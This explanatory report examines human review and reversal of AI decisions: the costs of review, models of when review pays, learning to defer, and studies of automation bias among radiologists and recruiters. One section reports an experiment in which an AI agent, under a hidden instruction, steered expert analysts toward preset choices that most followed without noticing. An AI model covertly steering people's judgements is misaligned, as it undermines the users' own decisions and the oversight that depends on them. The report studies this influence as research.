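# Human review of AI decisions: what it costs, and whether people can still reverse what the AI decides

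## What do human review and reversal of an AI decision mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor what an AI system decides or does and step in when it goes wrong. Insurers, hospitals, employers and welfare agencies now use software to make decisions that clerks or specialists used to make, and they must choose how much of that work a person checks, and when. Prior review means checking a decision before it takes effect, and reversal means undoing all or part of it afterward. "Human oversight" covers both, although they cost different amounts and fail in different ways.

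### One claim, three moments

Home contents insurance in Australia usually covers food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. Since July 2025 the insurer Allianz has used seven AI programs to handle such claims for up to 500 Australian dollars. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imagined customer who claims 250 dollars after a 20-hour outage. One program plans the work and another looks after data security. Others check her policy, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud and work out the payment. The last one writes a summary for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The programs take less than five minutes. The whole claim used to take four days or more and now takes a day or a few hours, nearly all of it after the programs have finished.

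The employee who reads the summary acts before the decision takes effect. Allianz doesn't pay Laura until the employee approves it. A person can also act while the system runs. Suppose the weather program starts matching claims to the wrong storm, and the reviewers miss it for a week. A supervisor who then spots the pattern can interrupt the system to prevent further errors. The third time a person can act is after a decision has taken effect. The customers whom Allianz wrongly refused during that week are still owed money, so somebody has to find their files, reopen them and pay.

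Allianz skips the first moment in another part of its business, German pet insurance. According to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, software processed 49.7% of claims there in 2025 with full automation, and simple claims were paid within hours. Human experts handle cases in which the system is uncertain. This is selective review, in which a person sees only some cases, chosen by risk or by the AI's uncertainty. Customers can always reach a human contact, who is probably the first person able to do anything about a claim the software settled wrongly but with high confidence.

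### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

With a human in the loop, a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, as with Laura's claim. With a human on the loop, the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Under full automation, which some writers call "human out of the loop", nobody approves or watches the individual decisions, and people get involved only afterwards, if at all.

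Part of this vocabulary comes from the debate about weapons. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report used "on the loop" for robots that select targets and use force under an operator who can override them. It added that some of these weapons are effectively "out of the loop" because human supervision is so limited. Similarly, an office supervisor who oversees ten thousand decisions an hour on one screen is only nominally on the loop.

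Organisations use the terms loosely. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI add a third, "human in command", which usually means that people decide at a high level how the system works. Allianz calls the human in the loop a core principle of all its AI applications, but describes this as designated people who monitor the AI and can intervene or correct outcomes. That is a human on the loop, and it is compatible with paying half of all pet claims automatically. When an organisation promises a human in the loop, it is worth asking whether a decision can take effect without one.

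Even a required approval can leave the person with little influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) treats the human as an "oracle", a term from the theory of computation for a source that a machine can consult while it works. In "trivial monitoring", the person can halt the machine but cannot change its answer. In an "endpoint action", the machine consults the person once, at the end, and the person's answer becomes the result. In an "involved interaction", the machine and the person go back and forth with no fixed limit. In the paper's example of a route planner, these correspond to a driver accepting or refusing a single route, choosing among several, or answering questions along the way and perhaps ending up taking the train. By this standard, a claims handler who can only accept or refuse the software's figure does trivial monitoring, however senior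 she is.

### Disregarding, overriding, stopping, undoing

People often speak of "human control" as if it were one ability. It is at least four, and the claims office shows the differences.

| Act | Example | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Disregarding an output | A handler ignores a fraud warning and decides on her own reading of the file | The warning itself, and all other claims |
| Overriding an output | A handler replaces a proposed refusal with a payment | All other claims |
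| Stopping the system | A supervisor switches off the weather program | Every decision that has already taken effect |
| Undoing a decision | Staff reopen a refused claim and pay it | The fault in the software, which may produce the same error tomorrow |

The kind of control a person needs over an AI system depends on what the system is used for. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) suggest that a factory robot might need a stop button or manual controls, while for a tool that rates university applicants, a person may only need to be able to overwrite or disregard its output and report problems to the provider. They also list intervening during execution and reversing faulty decisions as separate kinds of influence.

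Stopping is the act people most easily mistake for the others. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, separates it from intervention, by which he means a temporary change after which the AI resumes. In his example, a driver sees a group of small children coming, pauses a self-parking car until they have passed, and then lets it carry on. An emergency stop ends the process, and in the model of Chiodo and colleagues the machine then halts with no output. Neither a pause nor a stop undoes what the AI has already done. If the car has already hit and dented a bollard, pressing the stop button does not repair the damage.

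One person rarely holds all these powers, and reversal tends to need several people. The operator, the trained employee at the screen, can usually disregard or override an output alone in the case before her. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this real-time oversight and gives the example of a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient. The organisation holds broader powers. In the same hospital, a clinical lead can suspend the AI for certain conditions, developers can retrain it, and a compliance officer can use patients' reports to demand retraining. The affected person cannot override the decision, but she can complain or appeal, and she is often the only one who knows it was wrong. A court or regulator, where the law gives it the power, can order an organisation to change a decision or stop using the system.

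### What makes oversight effective

A person can hold a power on paper and be unable to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took up this problem in September 2025. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) counts oversight as effective only if it has a tangible good influence on outcomes, above all by preventing or reducing harm. It sets four conditions:

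- The system gives the operator the means to intervene and, when necessary, to override its decisions.
- The operator has the information she needs to understand and evaluate those decisions.
- She has agency: she really is able to override when that is appropriate.
- She has fitting intentions, which means that she actively tries to keep the system's decisions fair and to respect people's rights.

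The EDPS took the list from Sterz and colleagues, who argue that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it, she knows of both the risk and the action, she can carry the action through, and she wants to. Sterz and colleagues also require self-control, and worry about an overseer of driverless vehicles whose job is so dull that her mind wanders. The EDPS changed this condition to agency, which depends more on the employer, because operators can use it only if they need not fear consequences for overriding the AI.

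Organisations are therefore responsible for much of what the EDPS recommends. They should give operators authority, relevant expertise, decent working conditions and training that includes examples of the system's failures. They should also allow enough time for the task, since confirming that a photograph shows a person driving is quicker than judging whether it shows an offence. Poland's employment service failed to provide several of these conditions between 2014 and 2019, when it used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

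It is harder to ensure that reviewers have the right intentions than to give them enough time. Even reviewers with time, knowledge and authority may put other goals ahead of fairness. The EDPS cites an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, others from one that was not. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness.

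The EDPS focuses on what an operator can do before the output takes effect. It is wary of relying on later checks of a sample of cases, since the harm may already have happened and people outside the sample may get no remedy. Its conditions therefore fit prior review best. Someone who has to reverse a settled case also needs things like a record of what the system did and authority over the money or the file.

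### The two arguments

One objection to routine prior review is that every check takes paid working time while the customer waits. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on its price, the errors it stops and the harm those errors would do. Even the EDPS accepts that checking every decision is often impractical where volumes are high. A more serious objection is that review may achieve very little. Organisations commonly adopt AI hoping it will decide better than their experts, and then, as Sterz and colleagues note, appoint those same experts to catch its mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task" in 1983. Reviewers let wrong outputs through and sometimes overturn correct ones. Sterz and colleagues, who want oversight to work, describe the research as mixed: operators have caught machine errors in some settings, but critics see no good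 evidence that people and AI together reliably decide better than either alone. A weak check can also do harm, because an organisation can use it as an excuse to deploy a system that it ought to have fixed. Herrmann argues that if users have to step in repeatedly, it would be better to replace or reconfigure the AI.

The argument for keeping people able to reverse decisions starts with those harmed by errors, who are not helped by a system being right on average. A clerk's mistake usually affects one file, but a software fault recurs in every file that fits the pattern until someone with the power to change the result notices. Herrmann points to welfare fraud detection systems whose findings have automatic consequences, with no official able to intervene, and warns that such processes can harm particular groups most, such as people with dual citizenship.

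The same argument also applies to responsibility for the error. According to Sterz and colleagues, someone is morally responsible for an outcome only if she had the power to affect it, enough knowledge of the situation and control over her own actions. By this standard, nobody in an organisation is morally responsible for a decision that nobody there could have changed. Adding a powerless reviewer makes matters worse, since she may be blamed for a failure she could not have prevented. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

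One can accept both arguments, because the complaint about cost concerns prior review and the demand for a way back concerns reversal. An insurer could let the AI decide small claims without prior review and employ people who can reopen any of them. This works only if someone finds out about the wrong decisions and a later correction repairs the damage. A refusal to pay for 250 dollars' worth of food meets these conditions fairly easily, at least if Laura complains, but a missed haemorrhage on a brain scan does not.

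### Why AI agents make this harder

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through many actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. They describe five roles for the user, from least to most agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A user acting as a collaborator can take over the agent's work at any time, while one acting as a consultant may only be able to pause the agent and ask for changes. They argue that the level of autonomy is a design choice, and that even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step.

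The objection that human review takes too much time is strongest when the agent must ask before every step. Laura's claim needs one approval, but a task with two hundred actions would need two hundred, which would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Feng and colleagues also see a risk that such approvals become meaningless. A single approval at the end would take less time, but most of the actions would already have taken effect. Gaube and colleagues suggest that real-time oversight may not be feasible at all where several agents or models interact.

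Reversal gets harder too. The AI may have taken a chain of actions, with later ones building on earlier ones, rather than made a single decision, so somebody must first work out which action did the damage. Some actions cannot be undone, such as sending a message that the recipient has already read. Feng and colleagues describe a highest level of autonomy at which the user's only control is an emergency off switch, and they leave open what should happen after the user presses it.

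## What does human review cost, and when is it worth paying for?

An insurer that has people read every claim before payment must pay their wages, train them, and build them a screen that shows what the AI did. Each claim also has to wait until somebody opens it, as the storm claims at Allianz do. Reviewers sometimes replace a correct decision with a wrong one, and the harm from those errors will not appear in any budget.

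### What organisations pay

Published figures on the cost of human review are scarce. The most detailed official one comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the European Commission ordered while preparing the EU's AI Act. The study puts the cost of human oversight at €7,764 for one AI system. Of this, €6,400 a year pays for a tenth of a data scientist's time and €500 pays for software. The remaining €864 covers 27 hours of staff time, at €32 an hour, to arrange hiring, upgrades and training.

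The estimate looks more precise than it is. Renda and colleagues said they did not know how many existing systems lacked enough oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether firms would have to redesign their systems. They showed experts a related estimate that used the same hourly rate of €32, and most of the experts thought the rate too low for AI specialists. The €6,400 estimate also suits a human on the loop much better than a human in the loop. At €32 an hour, it pays for 200 hours a year. If each check takes 15 minutes, that is 800 checks, less than 1% of the decisions at a firm that makes 100,000 a year.

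The cost of checking a single case can be estimated from offices that already do it. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households in the United States buy food, and some states have an experienced colleague check a caseworker's decision before the money goes out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a state where this check took under 5 minutes if the reviewer looked only at income. A broader check took about 7.5 minutes in timing exercises. At the European study's wage, the short check would cost less than €3 and the longer one less than €4. People made the decisions under review, but there is no obvious reason a reviewer would read the same file much faster if an AI had made the decision.

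The cost of delay is harder to estimate because it depends on what the customer is waiting for. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation said human oversight is especially harmful when a system must react very fast, such as in collision avoidance or high-frequency trading. Some also warned that human intervention could make outputs less accurate.

### When a review pays for itself

Five numbers are enough for a basic rule:

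- p is the AI's error rate.
- q is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and corrects.
- H is the harm that one uncorrected error does, in money. It is smaller where someone can cheaply reverse the decision later.
- c is the cost of one review, including the wait.
- f is the wrongful-change rate, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer turns into wrong ones.

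With probability p the AI is wrong, and the reviewer catches the error with probability q. An average review therefore prevents harm worth pqH. With probability 1 − p the AI is right, and the reviewer then spoils the decision with probability f. If a spoiled decision does as much harm as an AI error, the average loss from this is (1 − p)fH. Review pays when

pqH > c + (1 − p)fH.

Take an invented insurer whose AI decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Each error does €3,000 of harm, so without review the 2,000 errors cost €6.0 million. A review costs €8, which is a quarter of an hour at €32, and reviewing everything costs €0.8 million. If the reviewers catch half of the errors and never spoil a correct decision, they prevent €3.0 million of harm, and the insurer's checks are worth €2.2 million more than they cost. They would break even at a catch rate of only 13.3%, since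 13.3% of €6.0 million is €0.8 million. (Real catch rates vary a great deal from one task to another.)

Even a small rate of reviewer error can eliminate the surplus from review. If reviewers wrongly change 0.5% of the 98,000 correct decisions, 490 customers who would have had a right answer get a wrong one. That costs €1.47 million, two thirds of the surplus. At a wrongful-change rate of about 0.75%, or one correct decision in 133, the whole surplus is gone.

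If the reviewers are careful again, with f at zero, but the AI improves until it errs in 0.2% of claims, it makes only 200 errors. The reviewers still catch half of them, which saves €0.3 million, but review costs €0.8 million. Even reviewers who caught every error would save only €0.6 million, which is less than review costs.

| Invented case | Cost of review | Harm prevented | Harm from wrongful changes | Net result |
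|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs in 2%, no wrongful changes | €0.80m | €3.00m | none | gain of €2.20m |
| AI errs in 2%, reviewers spoil 0.5% | €0.80m | €3.00m | €1.47m | gain of €0.73m |
| AI errs in 0.2%, no wrongful changes | €0.80m | €0.30m | none | loss of €0.50m |
| AI errs in 0.2%, only the riskiest tenth reviewed | €0.08m | €0.18m | none | gain of €0.10m |

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a slightly different form of the same rule for software that reads financial documents. Review is worth paying for if it lowers the chance of an error by more than c divided by H. For the invented insurer, that is €8 divided by €3,000, or 0.27 percentage points. Reviewers who halve an error rate of 2% lower it by 1 point, which is well above that minimum, but halving a rate of 0.2% lowers it by only 0.1 points. An organisation should therefore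 set different confidence thresholds depending on how much harm an error would do. A misread account number may send money to a stranger, while a misread street name delays a letter, so the account number is worth checking even when the software's confidence is fairly high.

H is usually the hardest of the five numbers to find. An organisation that can't estimate it can use the rule to work out how harmful an error must be for review to be worthwhile. With the first set of numbers, the answer is €800. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies this method to a well-known experiment with management consultants, to work out whether using the AI was worthwhile at all. On a task that the experimenters had chosen because GPT-4 would do badly at it, consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes. Consultants with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes,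 but only 60.0% of them were right. They saved 11.5 minutes each and added 24.5 errors per hundred tasks, so using GPT-4 was worthwhile only if avoiding an error is worth less than 47 minutes of work, and the author doubts that many clients would agree to that.

The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) assigns separate costs to letting a fraudulent payment through and to blocking an honest customer's payment. It also accounts for frauds that the software blocks but a reviewer would have let through. An insurer could do the same, because wrongly refusing a claim may leave a family without a roof, whereas wrongly paying one costs the insurer money.

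### Reviewing only the risky cases

The improved AI in the example makes too few errors to justify reviewing every claim, but its errors are probably not spread evenly. Suppose a risk score identifies the riskiest 10% of claims, and these contain 60% of the errors. Reviewing these 10,000 claims costs €80,000. They contain 120 errors, of which reviewers catch 60, preventing €180,000 of harm. The benefit exceeds the cost by €100,000, whereas reviewing every claim lost €500,000.

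It also leaves more errors uncorrected. The reviewers miss 60 errors in the claims they read, and the 90,000 claims that nobody reads contain another 80. Reviewing those claims as well would cost €720,000 and save €120,000, so by the rule the insurer should not review them, even though this leaves 80 customers with wrong decisions.

Whether this review saves money depends on how well the risk score picks out errors. If the score were no better than chance, the tenth of decisions it selects would contain a tenth of the errors, and the insurer would spend €80,000 to save €30,000. To break even, that tenth has to contain about 27% of the errors.

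A good score also accounts for how much an error would cost. A €100 claim with a 3% chance of error has an expected loss of €3, while a €20,000 claim with a 0.5% chance has an expected loss of €100. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves more generally that if staff can review only a fixed number of cases, they should take those with the largest expected saving and stop early if the next review would cost more than it is expected to save. Under this rule, each additional reviewer adds less than the one before.

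Chohlas-Wood's simulation shows how much the choice of cases to review can matter. He used the records of American auditors, who thoroughly investigate a random sample of SNAP households every month, so the true errors are known. He compared ways of using limited review hours. In one, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and a reviewer searches the riskiest for mistakes. In another, a language model reads the file and flags a specific discrepancy, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. Under his main assumptions, using the risk model alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with the flags.

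This is because a flag makes the review faster and more likely to succeed. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer spends 5 minutes on each flag, that 80% of flags point to real errors, and that the reviewer corrects 80% of those. That works out at about 8 minutes per corrected error. In his model, searching one part of a file without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, so each correction would take 20 minutes even if every part searched contained an error.

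The flags were simulated, though. Chohlas-Wood took the errors that auditors had found, judged from their recorded causes which ones an AI could have detected, then left some out and added false alarms. He notes that nobody has yet shown how well generative AI finds SNAP errors in practice. The advantage held over a wide range of assumptions. But an AI can't flag what isn't in the file, such as income from a job the applicant didn't mention, whereas the risk model can at least send a reviewer to look.

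### From the reject option to learning to defer

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for when a pattern recogniser, such as a machine that reads printed characters, should refuse to answer (the "reject option"). If a refusal costs c and an error costs H, the machine should refuse whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds c divided by H. For the invented insurer, the AI would pass any claim with more than a 0.27% chance of error to a person.

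Chow's rule assigns the same cost to every refusal, whatever happens to the case next. That is reasonable if the reviewer is always right, but if reviewers catch only half of the errors, the threshold doubles to 0.53%. Reviewers are also better at some cases than others. The AI may rate two claims as equally doubtful, one because the photographs are blurred and the other because the policy has an unusual clause. A claims handler sees no more in a blurred photograph than the software does, but she may know the clause well, so only the second claim is worth her time.

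"Learning to defer" builds this into the system, which uses past cases to learn where the AI tends to fail and where the human tends to do better. As *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) recounts, Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a model should decide when to hand over a case by considering the accuracy and fairness of the model and the human together. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis by treating the prediction and the decision to hand over as one problem.

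Both the old method and the new fail worst when the AI is confidently wrong. A model's confidence is "calibrated" if it matches how often the model is right, so that 99 in 100 of the claims it decides with 99% confidence are correct. Selective review relies on confidence being close to calibrated. If the AI is 99.9% confident in its worst mistakes, they never reach a person, and adding reviewers for the doubtful cases will not catch them.

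*OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI, cites findings that models seldom abstain when it would matter clinically. It also cites work where calibration looked good on average but was poor for under-represented conditions, so letting the model abstain harmed patients with those conditions. An average can hide this problem because rare conditions contribute so little to it.

Handing a case to a human can also make the human's decisions worse. *OmniMed-Jev* summarises a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, which found that clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. A deferral system that assumes clinicians will perform as they do alone would therefore overestimate how well they handle the cases it gives them.

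Reviewers' reliability also changes over the course of a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier systems assume it is fixed, though people tire and fall into habits. Their system takes the expert's recent performance into account before sending her another case, and it outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. To use it, an employer would need to know quickly whether each of the expert's recent decisions was right, but many offices find out months later or never.

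Missing feedback is a wider problem. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists among its limitations that its method needs training cases with both the right answer and the experts' answers, and that it does not cover experts who change or are unavailable. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have a backlog, where the system has to learn from human feedback that arrives late and only for some cases. If people see only the doubtful claims, the organisation learns nothing about the confident ones, so somebody should also check a random sample of those, as the SNAP auditors do. This will correct few individual errors, but the insurer needs it to get a sound estimate of p, which every calculation above depends on.

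### How adding a person can make things worse

So far, the worst outcome of review has been that it cost more than it saved. Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, asks whether a human and a machine together can do worse than either alone. He simulated a firm that assigned 86.4 million tasks of low, medium and high difficulty to people, to machines or to both together. The model scored the performance of each attempt and converted the score into revenue after costs, with a penalty if the score was too low.

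On difficult tasks, pairing a person with AI was the most profitable arrangement if the two performed better together than their separate abilities suggested. When errors were very expensive, this held even with much stronger AI. If working together brought no such benefit, pairing was the least profitable arrangement and could lose money. For easy and medium tasks, full automation was usually the most profitable.

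Much of the bad result follows from how Zanardelli set up the model. A pair that gained nothing from cooperation received the average of the human's and the machine's scores, which can never beat the better of the two, yet it bore roughly the costs of both. Real review can do better. A reviewer who catches half of the machine's errors and spoils none of its correct outputs improves on the machine, whatever she would have scored alone. The averaging case is closer to a reviewer who overrules good and bad outputs about equally readily. Zanardelli calls the work a computational thought experiment and wants field tests. In the model, the kind of cooperation mattered more for profit than the size of the boost it gave, which is a reason to spend money on how people and software share the work before hiring more reviewers.

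The simulations also suggest why managers find a human reviewer reassuring. Within any one scenario, results varied less when people and machines worked together than when either worked alone, and consistent results feel safe even if they are always near zero.

In all of these calculations the catch rate is given, but in an office the reviewer partly chooses it by deciding how hard to look. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models that choice. In the model, a worker can do a task by hand, let the AI do it and check the result, or pass on the AI's result unread. She weighs her effort against what success and failure mean for her personally. Her employer has more at stake in the outcome and bears only part of the burden of her effort.

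A better AI can lead to worse work in the model. In the paper's illustrative setting, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand and the AI at 65%. A success is worth 14 points more than a failure to her and 26 points more to her employer. Suppose she is poor at spotting AI errors and values the effort of doing a task by hand at 1 point. Handing the task to the AI without checking its output would save her that point but lower the chance of success by ten percentage points, a loss of 1.4 points to her, so she keeps working by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, that loss falls to 0.7 points and she hands over every task. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and her employer, who gives her effort 30% of the weight she gives it, is 1 point worse off per task.

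The worker in this example is neither lazy nor biased. She hands all her tasks over to AI at once, because if handing over one is worth her while, so is handing over the next. Huang and colleagues think this may explain why accountability sometimes fails abruptly. They find that workers who are good at checking gain from AI, while a worker who is fast but checks badly can fall below the standard she used to meet. An employer can pay for careful checking, but the pay needed to keep reviewers attentive rises steeply as AI errors get rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

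*Counting the Bandages* reports a similar effect in AI reviewers. Those that knew the drafts' true error rate mostly checked either nothing or everything, switching near the point where checking became worthwhile. When 30% of the drafts were wrong but the reviewer had been told 3%, it checked less and let more errors through. Boredom presumably played no part. A reviewer who believes errors are rare has a good reason not to look, so an AI's reputation for accuracy can lower q.

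The evidence from real workers is much thinner. To show how an employer might apply the model, Huang and colleagues took one clinician from a public dataset of chest X-ray readings. They counted a reading as a success if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. Over 38 cases, the clinician succeeded in 44.7% alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, and the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. With the AI, the clinician needed about a third less time per case. From these figures, they infer that the clinician detected only 9.3% of the AI's errors, which would be too few even for the invented insurer. But the percentages are based on 17, 15 and 14 successes, so the inferred rate rests on a single X-ray that the clinician with AI got right and the AI alone did not. The rate should be treated only as an illustration, which is how Huang and colleagues present it.

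### Who pays for review and who bears the errors

The rule adds up costs and harms as if one party bore them all. Usually the organisation pays the reviewers, while much of the harm falls on somebody else. Suppose the invented insurer bears only €300 of the €3,000 that each error costs, because most of the customers it wrongs give up. At the original error rate of 2%, review is worth €2.2 million more than it costs overall. But the insurer would spend €0.8 million to save itself €0.3 million, so a manager who looks only at its accounts will cancel the review. Wrongful refusals may even raise the insurer's profits.

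Those accounts also leave out the effect of the delay on customers. In the first example, review produces a surplus of €22 per claim. If the €8 doesn't include the effect of the delay, and the average customer would pay more than €22 to get her money a day sooner, review does more harm than good, although the insurer's books would not show it.

SNAP is a rare case in which a legislature has deliberately shifted the cost of errors to the states that make them. State agencies decide who gets how much, but the federal government has historically paid the full cost of the benefits, so a state that overpaid was spending federal money. Under a 2025 law, states whose overpayments and underpayments together reach 6% of all benefits will have to pay at least 5% of benefit costs from October 2027. Chohlas-Wood reports that this could cost some states more than a billion dollars a year, which would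 make a five-minute check look cheap by comparison.

The law gives states a reason to find errors, but it does not make them bear the hardship of a household that gets too little food money. A state can also avoid the charge without reviewing anything, and some have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the program.

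## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Whether review is worthwhile depends heavily on how often reviewers catch the AI's errors and how often they wrongly change its correct answers. Researchers can measure both in experiments where they know the right answers. Reviewers caught about a fifth of the errors in some experiments and well over half in others. In several, people would have done better to accept everything the AI proposed.

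### How wrong suggestions mislead radiologists

Radiologists grade mammograms (breast X-rays) on a scale called BI-RADS, which reflects how likely cancer is. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI (*Automation Bias in Mammography*). The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

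| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct over all 40 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The third column is in effect the catch rate. The last column is the average of the two rates, weighted by the 28 correct suggestions and the 12 wrong ones. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as the supposed AI. The others lost more by departing from correct suggestions than they gained by fixing wrong ones.

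Dratsch and colleagues attribute the low catch rates to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence, in this case the image, shows it is wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described the bias in aviation.

A related effect is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own judgement towards it, whether it came from a machine or a colleague. An anchored radiologist may study the image carefully but start from the suggested category and move too little from it. These experiments rarely separate anchoring from automation bias, though the two call for different remedies. Telling a radiologist how often the AI errs might reduce automation bias, while anchoring is a reason to hide the AI's suggestion until she has reached her own judgement.

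The researchers in the mammography study acknowledged that they did not test how well the radiologists read without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore compares right advice with wrong advice, and right advice probably raised the first figure. *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the numbers directly to hospitals, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product.

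A smaller experiment did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both ways for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's mark. For moderately experienced readers the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable, but the AI's marks clearly changed the inexperienced readers' judgments.

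A missed cancer can kill the patient, which is far worse than the further scan and worry that a false alarm may cause. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader finds, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. Eye-tracking showed that radiologists looked less at the cancer cases the AI had missed. At least part of the harm therefore seems to occur before they weigh the evidence, because they search less and so have less to set against the AI's answer.

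### Experts who follow an AI agent's choice

The radiologists saw only a suggestion, but an analyst working with a current AI agent talks with it for an hour or more while it writes the code and explains the options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) tested how far experts working this way still make the important choices themselves. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and the study used its coding agent, Claude Code.

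In an experiment described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), fifty professional analysts had to estimate what an advisory programme had done for the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending it. Some of their choices had two defensible options, such as measuring success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. For each of these choices, the researchers picked one option at random and used a hidden instruction to make an AI agent promote it. The agent had to stay honest about the data and give way if the data clearly favoured the other option.

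The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Since the options were random, an analyst who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. We would expect a rate of 86% if the agent determined about 72% of the choices and the analysts made the rest independently. Only 15% mentioned the agent when they gave their reasons. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, adds that about half of the analysts surveyed later said the final recommendation reflected their own ideas more than the AI's.

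None of these analysts missed an error, because both options were reasonable, so 86% measures the agent's influence and says nothing directly about a catch rate. Going along with a competent colleague on a close call is often sensible, too. The result matters for review mainly because the analysts seem not to have noticed the influence. A reviewer who believes that a choice was hers has little reason to check it again, and her written reasons will not alert her manager either. (KIberblick notes one weakness: the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.)

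### Overruling the AI when it is right

Reviewers also reject machine advice that would have helped them, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Participants often did this in an experiment usually cited as proof that people trust machines too much.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 applications each for a software job, judging only the applicants' mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he had built the applications from an international survey that tests adults' skills. One group worked without AI. The other groups each had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and he told each group how accurate its AI was. Everyone could practise on the first 12 applications, and accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

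Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, about 75.4% with the weaker AI and about 74.4% with the better one. Chance could easily produce the one-point gap between the two AI groups (p = 0.52), so these figures don't support the common summary that "recruiters did worse with a better AI". The gap is clearer on a ten-point score that also counts how confident the recruiters were in each answer, but it is still borderline, with p-values of 0.05 and 0.06.

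The evidence on effort is firmer. Recruiters without AI spent 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker AI spent roughly 10 seconds longer, while those with the better AI spent no longer than recruiters without AI. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel". Recruiters made less effort when they believed the AI was good, although at least a tenth of its recommendations still needed correcting.

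Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, so the recruiters' involvement lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points. He thinks they intervened too much, and he would remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

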